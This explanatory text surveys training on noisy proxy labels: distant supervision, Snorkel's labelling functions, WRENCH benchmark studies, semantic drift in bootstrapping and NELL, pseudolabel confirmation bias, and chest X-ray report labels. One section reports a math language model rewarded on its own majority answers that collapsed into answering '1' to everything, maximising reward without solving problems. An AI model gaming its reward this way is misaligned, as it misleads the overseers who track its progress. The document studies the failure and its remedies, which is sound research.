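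The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the labels. NYT10's sentences are simpler than TACRED-RE's, its entities are closer together, and nearly all of them are proper names, whereas TACRED-RE also uses pronouns and common nouns. Shared vocabulary does not explain the result, though, because the model trained on TACRED-RE did far better on Biographical, which has more words in common with NYT10. A cleaner experiment would train one model twice on the same sentences, once with the database labels and once with human ones.

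## Hand-written rules as labels

A database match labels a sentence using outside facts, but people can also write rules that label text by its wording, such as "a film review that contains the word 'boring' is negative". A *labelling function* is a small program that applies such a rule, voting for a label when the rule's condition holds and abstaining otherwise. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train a model on the votes of many such functions, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a working system.

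One Snorkel task was to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. One labelling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease does, and abstains if the word is missing. Other functions look up the pair in a database, so distant supervision becomes one source of votes among several. A *label model* then combines the votes into a probability for each example, without clean labels. An *end model*, usually a neural network, trains on those probabilities.

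Rules can save a lot of work. In a two-day workshop, 14 researchers learned to write labelling functions that find married couples in news articles. Their models reached an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on as many labels as a person could produce by hand in seven hours.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A small hypothetical example shows how a label model can estimate accuracy without knowing any right answers. Three rules label film reviews as positive or negative:

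- Rule A looks for "recommend" (positive) or "avoid" (negative).
- Rule B looks for "exciting" or "boring".
- Rule C looks for "loved" or "waste".

Suppose rules A, B and C are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of the reviews they vote on, and their mistakes are independent. Nobody knows these accuracies, but anyone can count how often two rules agree on the reviews where both vote. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%.

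The accuracies follow from these three numbers. For a rule with accuracy a, let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rule. Twice the agreement rate of two rules, minus one, then equals the product of their c values:

c_A c_B = 0.48, c_A c_C = 0.32, c_B c_C = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c_A² = 0.64. So c_A is 0.8 and rule A is right 90% of the time. For larger sets of rules, Snorkel searches for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable, using the same agreements and disagreements.

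The equation also has the solution c_A = −0.8. Rules with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these do, so the method must assume that the rules are mostly right.

Once the label model has the accuracies, it can weigh conflicting votes. When positive and negative reviews are equally common, a review that A labels "positive" and B labels "negative" has a 69% probability of being positive. If C also votes "negative", the probability falls to 49%. A majority vote would treat that review as clearly negative. Ratner and colleagues found that, on six tasks, Snorkel's weighting improved the end model by 0.5 to 5.5 points over an unweighted average of the votes.

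### Rules that repeat each other

The calculation fails when rules make the same mistakes. Suppose someone replaces rule C with a near-copy of B, so that the two agree on 100% of reviews and are both right 80% of the time. Each agrees with A on 74% of reviews. The same equations give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 74%. When A disagrees with the other two, the label model assigns zero probability to A being right, although A is right in 69% of these cases.

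Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten labelling functions. Five are identical and 50% accurate, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical functions as 100% and that of the other five as 50%.

Snorkel's users often wrote dependent rules, for example by searching for slightly different versions of the same phrase or by consulting overlapping databases. The system therefore searches the rules' votes for dependent pairs and includes the strongest dependencies in the label model. However, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) note in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that practitioners frequently ignore dependencies, and show that modelling too many can also cause substantial error.

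### Learning more than the rules

A keyword rule depends only on the text, so its errors are systematic. Rule B labels "never boring" negative every time. In the first section's notation, α(x) and β(x) are either 0 or 1 for each review on which the rule votes. An end model that fits such labels perfectly has only relearned the rules and is exactly as accurate as they are.

Ratner and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, an end model improves with more unlabelled data as fast as an ordinary model does with more clean labels. One condition is that, once the rules' votes are known, the text gives no further information about the true class. This is rarely true of language. If it were, no end model could improve on a good label model, because the votes would already contain all the relevant information.

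In practice, end models often improve on the votes. None of the 33 labelling functions for the chemical task voted on a sentence about "weakness after magnesium administration", but the end model correctly classified it as describing a chemical causing a disease. The table gives Snorkel's F1 scores on four tasks.

| Task | Label model | End model | Model trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
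| Chemical reactions | 33.8 | 54.1 | not available |
| Pain levels in medical notes | 74.9 | 81.4 | not available |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

Most of the improvement came from recall, which suggests that the end models found cases the rules had missed. On married couples, the end model did slightly worse than the label model.

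*SepLL* (Stephan, Kougia and Roth, 2022) trains a network with one branch for the class of a text and another for details specific to each rule. The network adds the two branches to predict which rules match, but only the class branch provides the final answer. The paper tests it on datasets from *WRENCH* (2021), a benchmark that supplies ready-made rules, called labelling functions, with each dataset. On most datasets, the network classified texts that no rule matched almost as well as texts with matches, so it had learned more than the rules' keywords. It had still learned the keywords, though, since it could predict which rules matched a text.

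### The early peak in clean accuracy

Whether an end model improves on its rules depends on when training stops, and choosing that point requires clean labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this on eight WRENCH datasets in *Weaker Than You Think*. The last column of the table gives the score of the rules alone, combined by majority vote. The score is accuracy for the first six datasets and F1 for the last two, where the task is to mark names in text.

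| Dataset | Task | Classes | Rules | Score of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news article | 4 | 9 | 81.2 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of a film review | 2 | 5 | 73.9 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of a business review | 2 | 8 | 73.3 |
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 68 | 62.6 |
| SemEval | Relation between two nouns | 9 | 164 | 77.3 |
| ChemProt | Relation between a chemical and a protein | 10 | 26 | 55.1 |
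| CoNLL-03 | Names in news | 4 | 16 | 60.4 |
| OntoNotes | Names in varied text | 18 | 17 | 58.9 |

The rules are simple. For IMDb, one rule labels a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another labels it negative if it contains "than this" or "than the film".

Zhu and colleagues compared five ways of training RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on such labels. The simplest was ordinary training on the weak labels. L2R weights each example so that the model does well on a small clean set. MLC uses a similar process to correct labels instead of weighting examples. BOND and COSINE continue training on the model's own predictions, with safeguards against errors.

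Each method has settings to choose, including when to stop training. Researchers usually choose them by testing candidate models on clean *validation* examples, which they keep out of training. When Zhu and colleagues did this, all five methods beat the rules on average. When they used the rules to label the validation examples too, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. L2R and MLC cannot run without validation data.

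The training curves suggest why. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on weak labels and repeatedly scored it on test examples against both the clean and the weak labels. Early in training, its predictions matched the clean labels better than the weak ones it was trained on. With further training, they moved towards the weak labels and lost much of this advantage. This decline is the strong form of Goodhart's law described in the first section. A model stopped near its early peak in accuracy on the clean labels can therefore be considerably more accurate than the rules that labelled its training data. A validation set labelled by the same rules will not reveal the peak, because its labels contain the same errors.

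The peak also depends on what the model learned before this training. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words of general text fitted the weak labels faster than the clean ones and rarely beat the rules. The standard version was pretrained on thousands of times as much text. This probably helped it learn what generally makes a review positive, which explains most of the weak labels, before it learned the exceptions that particular keywords create.

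In the previous section, the facts BERT had stored made the proxy easier to exploit. With keyword labels, even a poorly trained model can detect the keyword, and extra knowledge gives a model an alternative to relying on the keyword.

### Which clean examples help

A team that has clean examples can also train on them. Zhu and colleagues found that on most of the classification datasets, RoBERTa trained on 10 to 20 clean examples per class matched or beat COSINE, which used the same examples for validation and trained on thousands of weak labels. On OntoNotes, RoBERTa needed 400 clean sentences to do so, about 0.3% of the number COSINE trained on.

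Training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones was the best way to use both. After this second stage, the simplest of the five methods did about as well as L2R and COSINE. But with 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

The choice of clean examples also matters. Zhu and colleagues varied the *agreement ratio*, the share of clean examples whose weak label was already correct. Performance dropped substantially when the ratio exceeded 70% and was best at around 50%. Even a ratio of zero worked fairly well on most datasets. Clean examples can teach the model to stop relying on a keyword only if the keyword rule mislabels them, as with a negative review that contains "talented".

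A random sample may therefore be a poor choice. The IMDb rules are right on about 74% of reviews, so a random set of clean examples would have an agreement ratio of about 74%. An annotator would have to check nearly 100 reviews to find 25 that the rules get wrong.

### Harder tasks and better rules

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results on six of the datasets but argued that the benchmark is too easy. Most of its tasks have only a few classes, of similar size, and need no special expertise, and some of the rules are carelessly written. Their new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has harder tasks. The task in Banking77 is to sort customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, in Amazon31 to sort product reviews into 31 categories, and in Claude9 (unrelated to the AI model Claude) to find eight kinds of unfair term in online contracts.

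For each task they looked for the *crossover point*, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with methods that also use weak labels. It was below 200 on four of the six old datasets but above 1,000 on Banking77 and Amazon31. On Claude9, training on clean labels alone did not catch up even with all 200 of them. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for Claude9, an F1 score that counts every class equally.

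| Task | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Weak labels, then clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Banking77 | 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| Amazon31 | 726 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Claude9 | 100 | 25.3 | 48.3 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

The high crossover points conflict less with the earlier results than they seem to. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels come to only 13 per class, which is within the range Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on most classification datasets. On Amazon31, the advantage of weak labels falls to one point by 726 clean labels.

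The comparison also leaves out the 250 labelled examples that the Banking77 rule writers studied, which the model trained only on clean labels did not receive. If these are counted, 500 clean labels give 75.2% accuracy with or without rules. The result for Claude9 is more reliable, since its rules required only 24 labelled examples and a law graduate student's knowledge. Over 90% of Claude9's sentences belong to one class, so a small set of clean labels contains very few examples of each unfair term, and a rule can supply many more.

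Better rules also help. For ChemProt, Zhang and colleagues consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience and fixed simple faults, such as a rule for "not" that also matched "notable". This raised the precision of the combined votes from 55% to 63% and the crossover point measured by F1 from about 800 labels to about 1,600.

Together, the two studies support using rules as a first stage of training when each class has few clean labels, especially if some classes are rare. Neither shows that rules can replace clean labels. Zhang and colleagues used clean examples to decide when to stop training, and got their best results from models they then trained on those examples.

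### Correcting rules by cross-validation

Some methods try to correct the rules without clean labels. For example, *ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) uses cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and makes predictions for the rest. General methods for finding label errors usually split the data at random, but ULF splits it by which rules match, so that the model's predictions can be used to check a group of rules whose labels it was not trained on.

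One rule for labeling a dataset of YouTube comments treats the word "my" as a sign of spam. This works for "check out my channel" but not for "my daughter is a big fan". ULF first trains a model on comments that other combinations of rules match. The model then classifies the remaining comments, and ULF keeps only its confident predictions. If many comments containing "my" appear to be genuine, ULF moves part of that rule's vote from "spam" to "not spam". It then relabels all the comments with the adjusted votes and trains a final model.

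In one case, a comment asking people to subscribe to a singer's channel had two votes for each class. After the adjustment, it had 2.42 votes for spam and 1.58 against, which gave the correct label. Across six datasets, ULF had an average score of 68.4, compared with 66.8 for the best alternative, and it scored highest on four.

Sedova and Roth warn that the method may not work well if most of the rules are highly unreliable. Shared mistakes are also likely to be a problem, because a model trained on one set of rules can't be used to find an error in another set if both sets contain it.

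### Rules that fail for some groups

The label models described so far give each rule a single accuracy for all inputs, but a rule can work well for one group of people and badly for another. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that uses a minimum credit score to label good borrowers. Immigrants have had less time to build a credit history, so the rule may reject many who would repay.

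Shin and colleagues measured such differences on Adult, a dataset of census records. One of their labelling functions was 90% to 100% accurate in one group and only 60% to 70% accurate in the other. In their mathematical model, each labelling function is most accurate at some typical case and less accurate for cases further from it. They prove that a labelling function can be no more accurate than a coin flip for a group far enough from the typical case, even when a model trained on true labels could treat both groups fairly.

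Their repair first estimates each rule's accuracy in each group from how often the rules agree. If a rule's accuracy differs enough between the groups, the repair replaces its vote on each member of the less accurately labelled group with its vote on a similar member of the other group. Some versions first shift one group's data to line up with the other's, so that a credit score, for example, is compared with what is normal for the person's group.

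The results are mixed. On a bank marketing dataset, the version without this shift raised accuracy from 67% to 88% and cut the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 54 to 11 percentage points. On Adult, a version with a linear shift lowered accuracy from 72% to 56% and widened the difference from 48 to 89 points. On a dataset of online comments, another version nearly removed the difference between groups, but F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.05. A model with an F1 that low detects very little of what it is meant to find, and a model that flags almost no comments will show little difference between groups.

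### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write labelling functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes prompts for generating them with models such as OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing system. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), a language model is given labelled sentences and told to list at most ten keywords or text patterns per function. It is also told that the patterns should generalise and not be "overly specific". *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) formalises the problem of generating labelling functions automatically.

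General patterns apply to more examples but can also be wrong more often. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write keyword rules for four of their tasks. Its rules covered more examples than the human-written ones on three of the tasks but were less precise on all four. Precision was 26% for GPT-4o's rules and 70% for the human ones on Amazon31, 62% and 81% on Banking77, and 15% and 91% on Claude9. Current models are far more capable and may write better rules.

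Rules with a precision of 15% or 26% come close to the case in which Sedova and Roth expect cross-validation to work less well. Rules from a single model may also share its misunderstandings of a task, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that they are accurate.

A language model can also label the examples directly. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 250 test examples per task. It did poorly on ChemProt and Claude9, which require expert knowledge, and well on Amazon31, though they note that it may have seen those public reviews during training.

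## Models that train on their own labels

A model can also label its own training data. It learns from a few correct examples, labels new ones and then trains on those. The databases and rules in the previous sections were fixed before training began, so their errors stayed the same however the model changed. When a model labels its own data, the labels change with the model, and a mistake in one round can cause more in the next.

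### Semantic drift

Bootstrapped extraction builds a list of terms, such as cities, from a few *seeds* that a person supplies. A program searches a large body of text for phrases that contain the seeds, keeps the most typical phrases as patterns, and adds other terms that fit those patterns. The longer list then yields new patterns. Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, follow a list of cities through this process:

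| Round | Terms added to the list of cities | Patterns learned from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle, Cupertino | "mayor of X", "live in X" |
| First | San Francisco, Austin, denial | "X is home of", "traits such as X" |
| Second | Berlin, anxiety, selfishness | |

"Live in X" is a reasonable pattern for finding cities, but it also matches "live in denial." Once "denial" is on the list of cities, the model learns "traits such as X" as another city pattern and adds "anxiety" and "selfishness" to the list.

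Computational linguists call this *semantic drift*. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) describes it as ambiguous or wrong terms and patterns entering the process and then dominating it. Even a correct term can start the drift if it is ambiguous. For example, a list of women's first names that correctly gains Iris and Rose can then start to collect other flowers.

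Here the intended concept Y is whether a term names a city, and the proxy label Ỹ is whether the term fits the patterns learned so far. The errors are systematic, as with keyword rules, but the program generates its own rules and changes them every round.

### Categories that exclude each other

In 2007, Curran, Murphy and Scholz introduced a remedy called *mutual exclusion bootstrapping*, which grows many categories at once and lets each term and each pattern belong to only one. Murphy and Curran describe each round in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. The program counts how often every pattern occurs with the terms in each category, discards patterns that occur with more than one category, and gives each category its most frequent remaining patterns. It then selects new terms in the same way. If a list of emotions that included "anxiety" grew alongside the list of cities,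 "traits such as X" would match terms in both, and the program would discard it.

Murphy and Curran acknowledge that the assumption behind the method is false, since "French" is both a language and a nationality. The method therefore discards some useful patterns. It still worked fairly well on names in web text, where, on average, 78% of the first 50 terms in each category were correct.

The method can block drift only into categories that it is also growing. Researchers therefore add *stop categories*, which are used only to collect terms that would otherwise cause drift. In Murphy and Curran's tests, these raised average accuracy from 69% to 75%. But researchers have to foresee where a list will drift to add the right stop category.

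### Detecting drift during extraction

McIntosh and Curran looked for a sign of drift that does not require such foresight. They reasoned that a list has probably drifted if a new term resembles the latest entries more than the first ones. Their drift score for a candidate term t is

drift(t) = (average similarity of t to the first n terms) / (average similarity of t to the last m terms).

Two terms count as similar if they appear among similar words. The program rejects any candidate that scores below 0.2, meaning the candidate is less than a fifth as similar to the early terms as to the recent ones.

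They tested the score on ten biomedical categories, such as antibodies and tumours, using text from 16 million abstracts. Each category started with five seeds and grew to 1,000 terms. The table gives precision for three stretches of the lists, with n = 100 and m = 5.

| Terms, in order of extraction | No drift check | Check after extraction | Check in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
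| 401–600 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 801–1,000 | 62.0% | 62.1% | 79.3% |

The same score improved results by 17 points when used during extraction but didn't help when used afterward. Removing a wrong term at the end leaves behind everything it brought in, whereas rejecting it immediately prevents it from producing new patterns. This is good evidence that most of the late errors resulted from earlier ones. If they had just been harder cases, the timing of the check would have mattered much less.

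The gain from the check varies with the seeds. The check made no difference to precision on terms 401–600 with the hand-picked seeds, but raised it from 66.8% to 73.1% over ten sets of randomly chosen seeds.

McIntosh and Curran also used this sensitivity to the seeds as a remedy. They ran the extraction 50 times, each time with different seeds drawn from an earlier run's output, and ranked terms by how many of the resulting lists contained them. Precision on the last 200 terms rose from 62.0% to 72.1%.

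### The Never-Ending Language Learner

The largest test of these ideas was the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon University system that continuously extracted facts from the web and retrained itself on them. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe its first 67 days in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. NELL started with 123 categories and 55 relations, each with 10 to 15 seed examples, and accepted 242,453 facts in 66 rounds.

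NELL had four components. One learned text patterns, one read lists and tables on web pages, one classified phrases by their words and spelling, and one inferred new facts from old ones. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 90% or if several proposed it with less confidence. It never removed an accepted fact.

| Facts accepted in rounds | 1–22 | 23–44 | 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
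| Precision, all facts | 90% | 71% | 57% |
| Precision, record labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision, cities | 92% | 80% | 96% |
| Precision, card games | 40% | 20% | 0% |

These estimates come from small samples, 100 facts per period for the first row and 25 for the others, but the overall decline is too large to be chance. Carlson and colleagues attribute it partly to difficulty, because the easiest facts came first, and partly to mistakes that led to further mistakes. In the card game category, casino spam produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL accepted 2,472 card games in the last period, more than twice as many as in the first two together, and none of the 25 sampled was right.

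NELL's categories constrained each other much as in mutual exclusion bootstrapping, and NELL also checked that the terms in a relation were of the right types. In a separate ten-round test, Mitchell and colleagues compared a version with these constraints against versions without them. Precision on categories was 90% with the constraints, compared with 41% for text patterns alone and 59% for web-page structure alone. Precision on relations improved less, to 95% compared with 69% and 91%.

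Agreement between components was a less reliable safeguard. NELL had correctly accepted "cookies" as baked goods. The text component then found the word in writing about web browsers, learned the pattern "X are enabled in", and proposed "persistent cookies". Another component, which scored phrases by the words in them, gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so the two agreed and NELL accepted the term. Carnegie Mellon University's project page, *NELL*, describes a "domino effect" of errors among baked goods after NELL added "internet cookies". Hand-written rules that share a mistake also mislead a label model by agreeing with each other.

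The researchers began intervening at round 100, spending about five minutes reviewing each category or relation every ten rounds. About a quarter of the 182 they checked at round 100 needed major correction, which often meant deleting everything accepted after a certain round. The estimated precision of the whole collection had fallen from 90% to 71%, but it recovered to 87% by October 2010.

Deleting wrong facts raises precision even if the system extracts new ones no better than before, so a later evaluation that checked new predictions is more informative. In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) ran versions of NELL from ten points in its history on the same text and checked each version's most confident new predictions. The version from round 166, which followed an unusually heavy period of correction, was more precise than those from rounds 261 to 731. Correction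 seems to have improved extraction for a while. The latest version, from round 886, was the most precise, at 85%. By then people had marked about 85,000 facts as wrong, so this later improvement does not show that NELL could have recovered without help.

Some errors persisted. NELL had learned that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one. The 2015 paper explains that a system cannot reliably find such errors by itself because it can check whether its facts are consistent with each other and with what it reads, but not whether they are true.

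### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

A *pseudolabel* is a training label that a model produces. For example, an image classifier with a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones can predict the classes of the unlabelled pictures and train on those predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model trained with a simple version of this method overfits to its own wrong labels, a problem known as *confirmation bias*.

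The log loss from the first section shows why wrong pseudolabels are hard to correct. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a wolf a 60% probability of being a dog. If the pseudolabel is "dog", the loss is lowest when that probability reaches 100%, so training makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. If the pseudolabel is the probability itself, the loss is already at its minimum, so training on the picture doesn't change the classifier. Neither pseudolabel pushes the classifier towards "wolf", so any correction has to come from other pictures.

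Arazo and colleagues use the network's predicted probabilities as pseudolabels and add two safeguards. The first is *mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two pictures, for example 70% of one and 30% of another, with their labels blended in the same proportion. This makes it harder for the network to memorise a wrong label for any single picture. The second is a minimum number of correctly labelled pictures in each batch, the small group of examples used for one training update. If only 500 of 50,000 pictures have correct labels, a random batch of 100 contains one of them on average, so the pseudolabels would almost entirely determine the update. With both safeguards, the method matched or beat the best results of the time on four standard image datasets.

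Confirmation bias gets worse as clean labels become scarcer. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures this bias by the accuracy of the pseudolabels at the end of training, and finds that better pseudolabels help most when they are added early. This fits the results on semantic drift, where errors did less damage if the program caught them before they spread.

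### Language models that reward their own majority answer

Language models now learn much of their mathematics by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the known answer with the model's own most common answer. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that gave the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

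This can help because the most common answer is often right when a single attempt is not. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. The correct answer will almost always win the vote, and the reward will make it more common. But if the most common answer is wrong, the reward makes that answer more common instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, training on this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

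Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on three sets of competition problems and tested it on others. Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. On two of the sets, training on the majority vote did about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

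As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few unrelated characters or words and the number 1. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it returned the word "espionage" and the answer 1. (There are eight.)

The proof for a single problem does not predict this, since 1 was not the model's most common answer to each problem at the start. It happens because the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems. A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself every time and earns the full reward without doing any mathematics. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, and someone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going unusually well.

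Other researchers have seen similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes settled on the answer 0, even in a case where its reasoning steps were correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that prolonged training on majority votes failed for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, and that prolonged training on the model's own confidence failed for all of them.

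### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The early gains are larger than the proof for a single problem suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own majority answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The accuracy of its majority answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, its average single attempt was more accurate than its majority answers had been before. This could not have happened if training had only made each majority answer more common.

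Wilson and colleagues explain the result by looking at whole batches of problems. Each problem contributes a small change to the model's parameters, and training applies the sum. With correct labels, the contributions partly point in a common direction, which improves the model's reasoning in general. A wrong label adds an error to this sum, and the effect depends on whether the errors on different problems also point in a common direction.

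In simplified form, let a batch contain B problems, of which a share ε have wrong labels. Let μ be the size of each problem's contribution in the common direction, and s the size of the error from each wrong label. The useful contributions add up to μB. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as s√(εB). The ratio of error to useful change is then

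(s/μ) √(ε/B),

which halves whenever the batch becomes four times as large. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to sεB, and the ratio is sε/μ however large the batch is.

The researchers measured these directions in five models and found that the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated to each other as those from a random reward. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 problems. The update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the other problems in the batch influenced it far more than each problem's own wrong label did.

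They also deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. When they flipped up to 30% at random, the update kept its direction. It lost that direction when they flipped the same share by a single rule, rejecting the longest correct attempts and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. Random and systematic label errors differed in much the same way for the message classifier in the first section.

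These results concern the direction of individual updates and don't show how a long run ends. Training on correct answers still led to better final performance on new problems. Wilson and colleagues report how closely the errors align at the start and after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. They expect majority votes to fail when a model has the same misconception about many problems, or when it returns to the same problems until their errors accumulate. Habitually answering 1 is an extreme case of a shared error.

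### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues' most revealing remedy was to store the original model's majority answers and use them as fixed labels throughout training. A model that always answers 1 is then rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 1. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the best achieved with changing labels. Many of the stored labels were wrong, so the collapse depended on the labels changing with the model, not just on their errors.

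*Co-rewarding* also makes the shortcut harder to use, by comparing answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it. This method was more stable than majority voting and usually more accurate, even when majority voting used both versions of each question.

Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed most often, a selection that requires no clean labels. They saw no collapse in three passes through the data, and the model came close to the accuracy of one trained on correct answers to the full set. However, its answers soon agreed about 90% of the time, which left little reward to gain, and they note that a longer run could still collapse.

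A very small set of problems can have the same effect. Training on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition produced no collapse, although the model eventually gave nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem. The method rewards an attempt only relative to the others in its group, so once they all agree, training no longer changes the model. The gain over taking the original model's majority answer was limited.

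The other option is to stop training at the peak, which requires some clean labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used them to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to keep most of the gain.

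## Report text as labels for chest X-rays

After a hospital takes an X-ray, a radiologist examines it and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. Researchers training a model to find diseases in X-rays can run a program over these reports and use its output as labels, which is much cheaper than having radiologists examine every image again. But radiologists don't write reports to train models, and a report can differ from what its image shows. The intended concept Y is whether the image shows a finding, and the proxy label Ỹ is whether the program detects that finding in the report.

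### From image to report to label

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, in 2017. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) introduced the dataset with labels for eight findings, and a later version has 14. A program labels each X-ray by searching its report for keywords and checking for negations, so that "no pneumonia" does not count as pneumonia.

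*CheXpert* (2019) describes a similar program for Stanford's dataset of 224,316 X-rays, with more rules for negation and uncertain wording. The program labels each condition positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report's summary doesn't mention it. On a set of 1,000 reports, it recognised uncertain statements much better than the NIH program. *CheXbert* (2020) then trained a language model to label reports, first on the output of CheXpert's rules and then on radiologists' annotations. The model's F1 of 0.977 after the first stage measures only how well it had copied the rules.

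Better text processing reduces errors in turning a report into labels, but the report itself may not match the image. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) explains that radiologists often leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or doesn't need. A report may state only "no change compared to previous", which contains no keyword for the program to match. Radiologists also use information that is not in the image. For example, they may be more likely to call a cloudy area pneumonia if the patient has a fever.

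### Checking the labels against the images

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, examined 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14. Under the lenient standard in the table, a label is correct if the image could plausibly show the finding. The stricter standard is closer to normal clinical practice. The last column gives the precision that the dataset's creators reported for their labeling program, measured on reports from a different collection.

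| Label | Precision, lenient | Precision, stricter | Precision against reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not available |
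| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |

With 50 images per label and a single reader, each figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, no label scored higher against the images than against the reports, and Oakden-Rayner concludes that incomplete reports are a large part of the problem. Incomplete reports explain the last row well, since an image whose report omits a finding can end up labelled "no finding". They don't explain the errors in the other rows, because an omission can only remove a positive label. Those errors are more likely to come from information outside the image, disagreement between radiologists, or the reduced quality of the public images.

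"Emphysema" usually refers to a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. The labelling program did not separate the two meanings, and 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin. A model that fits this label well has mostly learned to detect the wrong condition. It could still score well on the test set, because the test labels came from the same program.

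Clean labels for chest X-rays are also hard to get. Another team had radiologists label some of the images by eye. Measured against those labels, the original labels had an F1 of 0.288, but individual radiologists reached only 0.35 to 0.44.

### Chest drains and pneumothorax

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung can collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Oakden-Rayner found a drain in 80% of the ChestX-ray14 images with a pneumothorax label. Many of these showed no other sign of the condition, probably because the treatment had worked. The share may be high partly because a patient may have one X-ray before treatment and several while the drain is in place.

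The chest drain is therefore a shortcut feature. It predicts the pneumothorax label, but a patient who has a drain has already been diagnosed. Patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal, have no drain for the model to detect.

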